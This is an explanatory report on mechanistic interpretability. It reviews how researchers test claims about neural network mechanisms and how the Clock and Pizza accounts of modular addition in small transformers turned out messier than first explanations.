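# When a neural network's algorithm proved messier than its first explanation

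## How a network's mechanism is explained and tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them slightly, example after example, until most of the outputs are right. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but nobody chooses the method the finished network uses to turn input into output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that method, the network's mechanism, by examining and altering the numbers inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's modern form to a 2020 research programme that treated networks as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms.

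Some of the field's best-known results describe a neat algorithm inside a small network or part of a large one. Researchers who later re-examined these networks, or trained similar ones, often found something messier. To follow their arguments, readers need a few terms and some sense of what each kind of experiment can prove.

### A network small enough to read

The task presents four symbols, each 0 or 1, in two pairs. The correct answer is "same" if the symbols match within both pairs or within neither, and "different" otherwise. Psychologists give versions of this task to children and chimpanzees. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network for it. The version below is the same except that two output weights have minus signs, which the task requires.

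Four inputs feed a first hidden layer of four neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The rule here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair is equal, h₁ and h₂ are both zero. If it is unequal, one of them is 1. The neurons h₃ and h₄ treat the second pair in the same way. A second hidden layer then computes

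g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = h₁ + h₂, g₄ = h₃ + h₄

and the output is y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄). Zero means "same" and anything above zero means "different".

| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | same |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different |
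| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | different |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same |

The numbers that a layer holds for a given input are its activity, or hidden state.

Networks that handle language need more parts. The network first converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, learned in training. It ends with one output per possible answer. Each output's value is called a logit, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's top prediction. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses attention to move information between positions in a text. An attention head scores the earlier positions for relevance and brings over a mixture of their information, weighted by the scores.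 Attention heads alternate with blocks of ordinary neurons called MLPs. As Barez and colleagues explain, each head and each MLP adds its own output to a running total at every position, so an experimenter can remove or replace one contribution and leave the rest in place.

### What it means to run an algorithm

The small network compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. Other algorithms give identical answers, such as counting the 1s and outputting "same" when the count is even, which matches the network on all sixteen inputs.

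It helps to distinguish three kinds of claim about a network. The first is about its function, meaning only which output goes with which input, and both algorithms satisfy it. The second is about its steps, meaning which intermediate results it computes. The third is about its parts, meaning where those results are located, for instance that the first comparison is in h₁ and h₂. Here we can tell from the weights which of the two sets of steps the network uses. The first layer outputs the same pair of zeros for 0, 0 and for 1, 1, so no later neuron could recover how many 1s there were, and the network cannot be counting.

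Geiger and colleagues turn this into a definition. A network L implements an algorithm H if some translation between them satisfies

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is a change that an experimenter makes inside the network, ω(i) is the matching change to a variable of the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm and running it. The definition therefore covers how the network behaves when changed as well as in ordinary runs, so a network doesn't meet it just by producing the same outputs as the algorithm. Unlike the hand-built network, trained networks seldom keep their variables in separate neurons. In a network trained on the same task, researchers could not match groups of neurons to the algorithm's variables until they had rotated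 the space of activity, which means describing the activity in terms of fixed mixtures of neurons. Researchers still disagree about how much translation to allow, because with no limit almost any network would implement almost any algorithm.

Models that perform a task about equally well can also rely on different numbers of attention heads to do it. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random starting point. The task was indirect-object identification. For example, if John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should supply "Mary". A set of heads counted as carrying the answer if pasting in their outputs from another prompt made the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. All ten models were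 91 to 99% accurate. The smallest such set had one head in two models, two heads in four and three heads in three, while the smallest set found in the tenth had five. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100% for most of training, yet the share of prompts that the best single head could decide fell from 93% to 29%. These results don't show whether the ten models follow different steps, but they do mean that a list of heads from one model is no guide to which heads matter in the others.

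### The tests, and what each leaves open

A network's weights are the most direct evidence of its mechanism. The weights leading into h₁ are 1, −1, 0 and 0, so h₁ can respond only to the difference between the first two inputs. Someone who can follow every weight through to the output can establish which algorithm the network uses. In larger networks, people usually read only part of the weights, and that part can fit more than one algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network. Both arranged the numbers in a circle in their embeddings, but their later layers used the circle in different ways.

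A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activity, such as whether the first pair of inputs is equal. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Geiger and colleagues describe a system that compares the first pair but computes its answer from a single function of all four inputs, without using the result of that comparison. A probe would still detect that result with perfect accuracy. A powerful probe may also compute the information itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels to see how well it still performs. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the information may be in a form the probe cannot read.

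Ablation means removing a part's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, and checking whether the network performs worse. With h₁ and h₂ at zero, the little network treats every first pair as equal and gets eight of its sixteen answers wrong. This shows that those neurons matter, but not what they carry. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a model's activity on "The Colosseum is in" reflects the language, the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Ablating a part that serves any one of these can make the model perform worse. A lack of damage is just as hard to interpret, because some language models have backup heads that compensate when a main head is removed. One study they cite estimated that this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

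Activation patching replaces the activity of one part of a network with that part's activity on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda run a model on "The Louvre is in", save its activity, run it again on "The Colosseum is in" with one piece of the saved activity pasted in, and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift in the answer points to parts that handle the landmark. The test therefore can't detect parts that treat both prompts alike. For example, patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's would not reveal the part that registers that the answer should be a country.

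The direction of the patch also matters. Pasting activity from a working run into a broken one shows what is enough to restore the behaviour, while pasting from the broken run into the working one shows what the behaviour needs. If the behaviour requires both A and B, restoring just one of them has no effect, so an experimenter who only restores parts one at a time will miss both. If either A or B is enough on its own, breaking just one of them has no effect.

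An interchange intervention is activation patching aimed at one variable of a proposed algorithm. For example, we can run the little network on 0, 1, 1, 1 with h₁ and h₂ set to the values they take on 1, 1, 0, 1. On either input alone, the network outputs "different". The hybrid run combines the first comparison from 1, 1, 0, 1 with the second from 0, 1, 1, 1, so under the pair-comparing algorithm it should output "same", and it does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied it to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, after training the model to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 1 to 4, the results of the swaps fitted an algorithm that still held the three numbers separately, so the adding had to come later.

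Of all these tests, successful swaps give the best evidence about steps, though they cover only the variables and inputs that someone tried. They can also mislead when the experimenter swaps a single direction in the activity instead of a whole part, because the swap may activate a normally dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from Makelov and colleagues, in which swapping one direction in an MLP cut the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while swapping the MLP's entire activity gave −8% on the same measure. Because the effect vanished when the whole MLP was swapped, it is hard to attribute to the network's normal operation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common such illusions are. More broadly, swaps can create activity that the network never produces by itself, and *Addressing divergent representations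 from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this happens often, across a wide range of methods.

Last come faithfulness scores, which apply to a circuit, a subset of parts that someone claims is enough for the task. The experimenter ablates everything else and measures what survives. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, use the score

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

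where m is the average margin by which the right answer's logit beats its strongest rival. The subscripts stand for the circuit (C), the full network (M) and a baseline with the circuit removed too (∅). A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the network's average margin, and scores above 1 are possible when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the network does.

The score depends on how the ablation is done. A published circuit of 26 heads for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small scores 0.956 when the ablated parts take average values and 0.644 when they take values from other prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had already found this sensitivity, and warned that a different method might have led the circuit's discoverers to a different algorithm. Small samples also cause errors. When He and colleagues used 100 prompts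 to judge whether a set of heads was good enough, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. Because the score is an average, a circuit can score well and still disagree with the network on particular prompts.

### Five ways to be messier

In this report, the "first explanation" of a mechanism means the earliest published account of it. The mechanism can turn out messier than that account in five ways.

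- The network may use a different algorithm, reaching the same answers by other steps. In modular addition, which wraps round like the hours of the day, the first explanation was that networks add angles (the Clock), and Zhong and colleagues found close relatives that average two points on a circle instead (the Pizza).
- It may run several algorithms at once, or several copies of one. The Pizza networks often hold imperfect copies side by side, and the copies make up for one another's errors.
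- There may be no overall procedure, only many partial rules that each push the answer a little. Arithmetic in language models is the case here, where one account proposes a "bag of heuristics", a crowd of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers.
- The information may sit in an unexpected code. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences can use what their discoverers called onion representations, which store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and not in a direction of its own.
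- The explanation may omit parts that shape the behaviour. The 26-head circuit that scored 0.956 reproduces only 15.2% of GPT-2 small's mistakes, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The steps of the first explanation may still hold if the network uses an unexpected code or the explanation omitted a part, but not if the network uses a different algorithm. The five can also occur together. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact, general mechanisms coexist with cruder heuristics inside the same model, so finding one is no reason to stop looking for the other.

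The published cases don't show how often a network's algorithm proves messier than its first explanation. Researchers published them because they had found something surprising, and a re-examination that confirmed the first explanation would have been less interesting. Barez and colleagues observe that work in the field often reports carefully chosen examples and may leave out failures, so a first explanation can also look clean partly because researchers showed the examples that fit it best. To estimate the rate fairly, researchers would need to choose a sample of networks before looking inside them.

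## Modular addition: the Clock and the Pizza in single networks

Modular addition suits this kind of sampling well because networks that learn it are small and take little compute to train. Sums wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. With a modulus of p, there are only p² pairs of numbers to add, so a researcher can test a trained network on every pair.

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published the first explanation online in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the full account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, starts to answer unseen questions correctly. To explain this change, the researchers had to work out which algorithm the network ended up with.

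### The Clock

Nanda and colleagues mainly studied a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, that learned addition modulo 113. Each prompt was two numbers and an equals sign, and the network gave its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, and after about 10,000 passes through them it got nearly all the others right too.

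The embeddings turned out to be very regular. A Fourier transform breaks a sequence of values into waves of different frequencies. Applied to the embeddings of 0 to 112, it showed sizeable waves at only six frequencies, and the later layers used just five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency k place each number a on a circle, at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

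When k = 1, the numbers are arranged around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. When k = 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the previous one, so the code goes around the circle fourteen times before it repeats.

On such a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. The network holds coordinates instead of angles, but two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the summed angle:

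cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The output weights then compare this point with the position of each candidate answer c:

logit = cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock.

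For 10 + 3 modulo 12, with k = 1, the two angles are 300° and 90°, so the coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), which is the point at 390°, or 30°, the position of 1.

One circle would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, modulo 113, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network adds the logits from all five circles, and only the right answer scores high on every one.

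The difficult step is multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b, because a layer of ordinary neurons only takes weighted sums and sets negative results to zero. Attention can multiply, since a head's output is its attention weight times the information it moves. In this network, both the attention weights and the information varied as waves in a and b, so their product contained terms such as cos wa · cos wb. Two heads did this, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two only strengthened the embeddings, so the products at the remaining three frequencies had to come from the MLP.

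### The case for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights from the MLP neurons to the logits. Ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost everything in those weights. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in activity. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

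They then ran ablations and measured the effect on the loss, the error score that training reduces. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the logits' content was slightly harmful. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activity halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by guessing evenly among 113 answers.

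The ablations show that the network depends on its circles and little else. They are weaker evidence about how it combines the circles, since the same ablations would break any algorithm built on those circles. The fit of the logits is better evidence for this, because the Clock's formula depends only on a + b − c, while other ways of combining the circles can produce logits that also depend on how far apart a and b are.

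Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, fed the same trained network points that lie between and beyond the embeddings of the task's numbers. If the MLP carried out the Clock's multiplication exactly, a tiny circle of inputs would come out as a tiny circle. Instead it came out as an ellipse, typically 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide, and at 1 to 21% of the points, depending on the frequency, the MLP also mirrored it. Fuentes and colleagues consider this consistent with the Clock, because the original claim concerned the waves that the network computes for the task's numbers. But it does mean that the multiplication formula describes the MLP's results on the task better than its behavior in general.

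Nanda and colleagues also analysed four more runs of the same design, as well as networks with other moduli, a second layer or more training data. The frequencies differed from run to run. They concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) used some variation of the algorithm. But while the Clock's formula explained about 98% or more of the logits' variance in several networks, it explained only 63.9% in one trained on 80% of the pairs, which still answered almost every test question correctly.

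### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues put that general conclusion to the test by making a small change to the architecture. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, like the network of Nanda and colleagues. In Model A they held the attention weights constant, so the heads could add the two embeddings together but could not multiply them. Both learned the task with circular embeddings, Model B by the Clock and Model A by the Pizza. (The opening sentence of the paper's fourth section has these labels the wrong way round.)

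The Pizza starts from the midpoint of the two embeddings. Because cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2), and a matching rule holds for sines, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor is a direction, at half the summed angle. The first factor sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative value puts the midpoint on the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. If the circle is cut like a pizza, each line runs down the middle of two opposite slices, and the network has to compute which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

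It can do so by doubling the midpoint's angle. Doubling turns half the summed angle into the whole, and it brings opposite directions together, since twice 180° is a full turn. Exact doubling would require multiplication again, but absolute values come close:

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

ReLU neurons can easily produce absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For a midpoint with coordinates (x, y), the difference |x| − |y| is roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. Comparing the result with each candidate answer, as in the Clock, gives

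logit ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's logits are the Clock's logits multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b.

| | 10 + 3 | 1 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the two numbers | 300° and 90° | 30° and 210° |
| Clock: summed angle | 390°, or 30° | 240° |
| Clock: answer | 1 | 8 |
| Pizza: midpoint | at 15°, 0.26 from the centre | at the centre |
| Pizza: doubled angle | 30° | undefined |
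| Pizza: answer | 1 | none |

For 10 + 3, the midpoint has coordinates (0.25, 0.07). The absolute-value recipe turns these into (0.18, 0.09), which points to 27° instead of 30° but is still closer to 1 than to any other hour. For 1 + 7, the two numbers are opposite each other, and every candidate gets a logit of zero. The sums 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have the same midpoint as 1 + 7 but different answers, so no method that uses only the midpoint could distinguish them. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints so close to the centre that the network easily gets their sums wrong.

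Trained networks use more than two absolute values. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues followed the weights for one circle through 44 hidden neurons, whose combined output closely matched a cosine at twice the angle. Almost every neuron contributed to only one circle, so the circles hardly interfered with one another. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running through all the inputs, which shows that the MLP doubles angles but not how its neurons do so.

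### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures for telling which algorithm a network uses. For one of them, gradient symmetricity, they computed the direction of change in each of the two embeddings that would raise a logit fastest. The score is the cosine similarity of these two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The gradients agree in the Pizza, where only the sum of the embeddings matters, but generally differ in the Clock, where the effect of changing a's embedding depends on where b is. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

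Model A's score is evidence against the Clock, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the Pizza. Constant attention passes on little besides the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients would agree whatever the later layers did with that sum.

Distance irrelevance is more specific. It looks only at the logits of correct answers:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

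where "spread" means standard deviation. A low value means that the distance between a and b largely fixes the logit, as the Pizza's extra factor implies. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues consider values up to 0.4 typical of the Pizza, and they rely on this measure when the two conflict.

The best evidence comes from comparing the formulas directly. Zhong and colleagues restricted Model A's embeddings to one circle at a time and recorded the logits for every combination of a, b and c. On each of the three main circles, the Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock's about 75%. The Clock's formula explained that much only because it shares a factor with the Pizza's. A correct account of Model A has to include the distance between a and b.

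The cut-down models' errors also fit the two algorithms. With one circle, Model A was 32.8% accurate, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain distances between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Model B was 100% accurate with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on distance. On a single circle, however, its logits varied with a + b, which the Clock's formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the final comparison with the candidate answers is imperfect when only one circle remains.

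### Pizzas in pairs

Model A had a further remedy for opposite pairs. Each of its three main circles had a partner, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza, with the numbers spaced at twice the angle. Two numbers that stand opposite each other on the main circle then land in the same place on the partner. For 1 + 7 modulo 12, the doubled angles are 60° and 420°, which are the same point, so the midpoint lies on the rim at 60°. The network reads this midpoint with a minus sign, which turns it round to 240°, where 8 stands on the main circle. In general the partner contributes

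logit = −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

This needs no absolute value because the midpoint on the partner circle lies along the full summed angle. When a and b are close together, the partner lowers the right answer's score, but the main Pizza is strongest in that case.

When only a partner circle remains, the formula explains about 97% of the variance in the logits. Model A reaches 100% accuracy with all six circles, but the partner circles matter little in the finished network. They reach only 16.7% accuracy by themselves, and removing them from the full embeddings lowers accuracy only to 99.7%. The three main circles alone reach 91.4%, so the embeddings apparently also hold something useful outside the six circles.

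Zhong and colleagues suggest that the partners form early to compensate for the main circles' weak spot, and that weight decay later shrinks them. In a constant-attention network trained for only 600 passes through its data, removing a partner-like circle cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, a larger drop than in the finished Model A. This is consistent with their suggestion, but a single snapshot isn't enough to confirm it.

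### Between the Clock and the Pizza

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers whose attention lay somewhere between Model A's and Model B's. A setting α, the attention rate, blends ordinary attention weights M with a constant grid of ones, J:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Among one-layer networks with circular embeddings, the Pizza was more common at low attention rates and the Clock at high ones, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks, which have longer embeddings and more neurons, the transition came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable, while an attention weight remains a single number at any width.

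But ordinary attention does not guarantee the Clock. After several attempts with very wide networks and fully ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues obtained one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%, both typical of the Pizza. In another network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. Some networks also fell between the two groups on both measures. These may be hybrids that use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, but Zhong and colleagues inferred this from the gradual change in the scores and did not examine the internal workings of such a network.

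These results don't refute the Clock as an account of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Zhong and colleagues trained new networks and found the Clock again in the one built most like the original. Adding an equals sign to the prompts, as in the original experiment, gave very similar results. But a small change in design produced accurate networks that work differently, so the Clock is not a general account of how networks do modular addition.

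The original network may still not be a pure Clock. At three of its five frequencies, the attention heads passed on roughly the sum of the two embeddings, which is also the Pizza's first step. However, the Clock's formula explained 95% of the variance in the original network's logits, compared with about 75% on Model A's separate circles. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute even the contrast between Models A and B, arguing in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that constant and ordinary attention lead to equivalent representations.

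### Networks without clear circles

The map of Clocks and Pizzas leaves out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, because they plotted only those whose embeddings were circular enough. Their circularity score measures how closely each of the first four principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, follows a wave of a single frequency. A perfect match scores 100%. The cutoff was 99.5%, and Models A and B scored about 99.8%.

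| Layers in the transformer | Share with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The discarded networks had also reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, since Zhong and colleagues had already dropped every run that fell short. Some arranged the numbers along a line, and others in Lissajous-like curves, the looping figures made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. Zhong and colleagues list these networks as a third, "non-circular" algorithm but left the analysis for later work, so the label describes the embeddings rather than a known procedure. They therefore established whether a network used the Clock or the Pizza for about a third of the one-layer transformers and roughly a tenth of the deeper ones.

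Even a small change in how a network joins its inputs also strongly affected what it learned. Zhong and colleagues trained simple networks without attention, some of which added the two embeddings while others placed them side by side. The side-by-side networks were less likely to form circles. One that did form them produced logits similar to the Clock's but with a visibly different pattern, which they also left unexplained.

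A network can have circles and still get a low circularity score. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the embeddings vary along them, so if two circles are about the same size, a single component can mix waves from both, which lowers the score. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) uses Fourier transforms to look for circles in modular addition networks because the transforms show circles more clearly than principal components do. The Lissajous-like curves might have the same cause, since plotting a wave from one circle against a wave from another makes such a figure even when both circles are intact. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that single-frequency waves describe the neurons well across several architectures, including the transformers that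 Zhong and colleagues designed. That makes it plausible that some of the discarded networks used circles too. The circularity score does not examine later layers, so it cannot show whether those networks then added angles, averaged points or did something else.

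## Modular addition: what hundreds of trained networks show

Embeddings are only a network's first stage, and two later papers studied its neurons. McCracken and colleagues examined transformers and attention-free networks with one to four layers, trained with many moduli and settings, and concluded that they all follow one abstract algorithm. An overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, then argued that the Clock and the Pizza are not distinct algorithms. The case for a shared abstract algorithm is stronger than the case against the Clock.

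### A common form for the neurons

Before a neuron applies ReLU, it adds up its weighted inputs. This sum is its preactivation. In what McCracken and colleagues call a simple neuron, a and b each contribute a wave of the same frequency f:

preactivation = cos(2πf(a − s_A)/n) + cos(2πf(b − s_B)/n)

Here n is the modulus, and the shifts s_A and s_B are values of a and b at which the neuron responds most strongly. The neuron's weights to the candidate answers c form a third wave, which peaks at s_A + s_B. A neuron that responds most to a = 3 and b = 4 therefore adds most to the logit for 7.

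Neurons with different frequencies look unrelated until we reorder the numbers. At frequency 5 modulo 12, for example, the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. Each step adds 5, because 5 × 5 is 25, which is 1 modulo 12. In general, when the frequency f and modulus n share no factor, the step size is the number that gives 1 modulo n when multiplied by f. If they do share a factor, the same calculation works after dividing both by their greatest common factor. Relabelling the numbers by position in this order turns the neuron's wave into one of frequency 1. After this remapping, sample neurons from a Clock network, a Pizza network and an attention-free network looked alike.

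The simple form fitted the first layer well in networks of every depth. In attention-free networks, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons in every layer with sums of such waves and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers this worked only for the first layer. Deeper layers also contained waves in a + b, which the Clock's multiplication produces. In narrow networks, many neurons also had a weaker wave at another frequency, but these weaker waves faded as the networks got wider.

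### Narrowing down the answer

The Chinese Remainder Theorem is a classical way to break one modular sum into smaller ones. For example, we can add 45 and 56 modulo 91 by working modulo 7 and modulo 13, since 91 = 7 × 13. Modulo 7, the two numbers leave remainders of 3 and 0, so the answer leaves 3 and must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. Modulo 13, they leave 6 and 4, so the answer leaves 10 and must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10, which matches the direct calculation, since 45 + 56 = 101 and 101 is 10 modulo 91.

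Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number. A neuron can respond to a coset if the neuron's frequency divides the modulus. Modulo 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers, so it takes the same value at 3, 10 and 17. But most of these experiments use prime moduli such as 59 and 113, which have no smaller factors except 1.

McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a run of numbers that are neighbours on the remapped circle:

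{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

In the algorithm that McCracken and colleagues call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, neurons at each of several frequencies pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer. Added together, their outputs favour the one number that fits at every frequency. For example, modulo 12, a cosine with frequency 3 that peaks at 0 is positive only at 0, 4 and 8, which form a true coset. With frequency 5, the cosine is positive only at 2, 7, 0, 5 and 10, which form an approximate coset around 0.

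The team had first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus had factors. But networks often learned one frequency that divided the modulus and others that did not, and neurons behaved much the same whether or not their frequency divided it. Networks trained modulo 66, however, favored exact cosets.

According to a theorem in the paper, simple neurons in the first layer activate only on approximate cosets. This is less informative than it sounds because any wave-shaped neuron satisfies it, as noted in the proof. An approximate coset can also cover half the circle, so it narrows down the answer much less than a remainder does. The main evidence for the algorithm is the fitted waves and the number of frequencies that networks learn.

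That number is the subject of a more substantial theorem. Suppose a network draws m frequencies at random, and each adds cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n) to the logit of candidate c. The right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

By the formula, a 90% chance of a gap of a tenth of m requires five frequencies at modulus 59 and only nine at modulus 5,900. The number of frequencies required grows with the logarithm of the modulus n, as does the largest number of factors the exact theorem could use.

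Trained networks followed this prediction, with one exception. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in networks with ordinary attention, constant attention and no attention. The moduli varied widely in size and included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely, except in the attention-free network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learned all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. Adding either trainable embeddings or another layer cut this to a handful. The theorem shows that a handful is enough, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why either change has this effect on training.

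These results don't show whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza. The theorem assumes logits without the Pizza's distance factor, and it concerns how many circles a network needs, not how the network combines a and b on each one. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On their account, Clock and Pizza circuits could likewise be two implementations of the same algorithm.

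### A disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tried to close that gap by studying the geometry of groups of neurons. They trained four designs on addition modulo 59: transformers with ordinary attention, transformers with constant attention, and attention-free networks that either add the two embeddings or place them side by side. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's preactivations trace across all input pairs (a, b).

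Write θa for 2πfa/n and θb for 2πfb/n. If a simple neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, then

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ) = (cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ

Every neuron in the group is then a mixture of the same two numbers, cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb, and φ sets only the proportions. These numbers are the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings, which is twice the midpoint used in the Pizza algorithm. Over all pairs, these sums fill a disc.

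If the two phases differ from neuron to neuron, the group needs the four numbers cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. The first two give a position on one circle for a, and the last two give a position on another for b. Together the circles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. According to the theorem, simple neurons whose two phases follow the same distribution almost surely trace one of these two shapes. The Clock's shape, a single circle with each pair at the angle θa + θb, cannot occur.

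But the theorem rules out the Clock by assuming that neurons are simple. The Clock computes the coordinates of the summed angle, which contain products such as cos θa · cos θb. A simple neuron's preactivation is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products. Whether real networks contain the Clock depends on how closely their neurons match that form.

### How alike the networks are

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one as an example of the Pizza and one of the Clock. They computed the principal components of the preactivations for one frequency group in each network. In both, two components explained more than 99% of the variance and showed the same disc. Nobody had previously described a disc inside a Clock network. In a side-by-side network, four components explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus. But the comparison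 covers only one frequency per network, and Nanda and colleagues had found attention heads multiplying at only two of their network's five frequencies.

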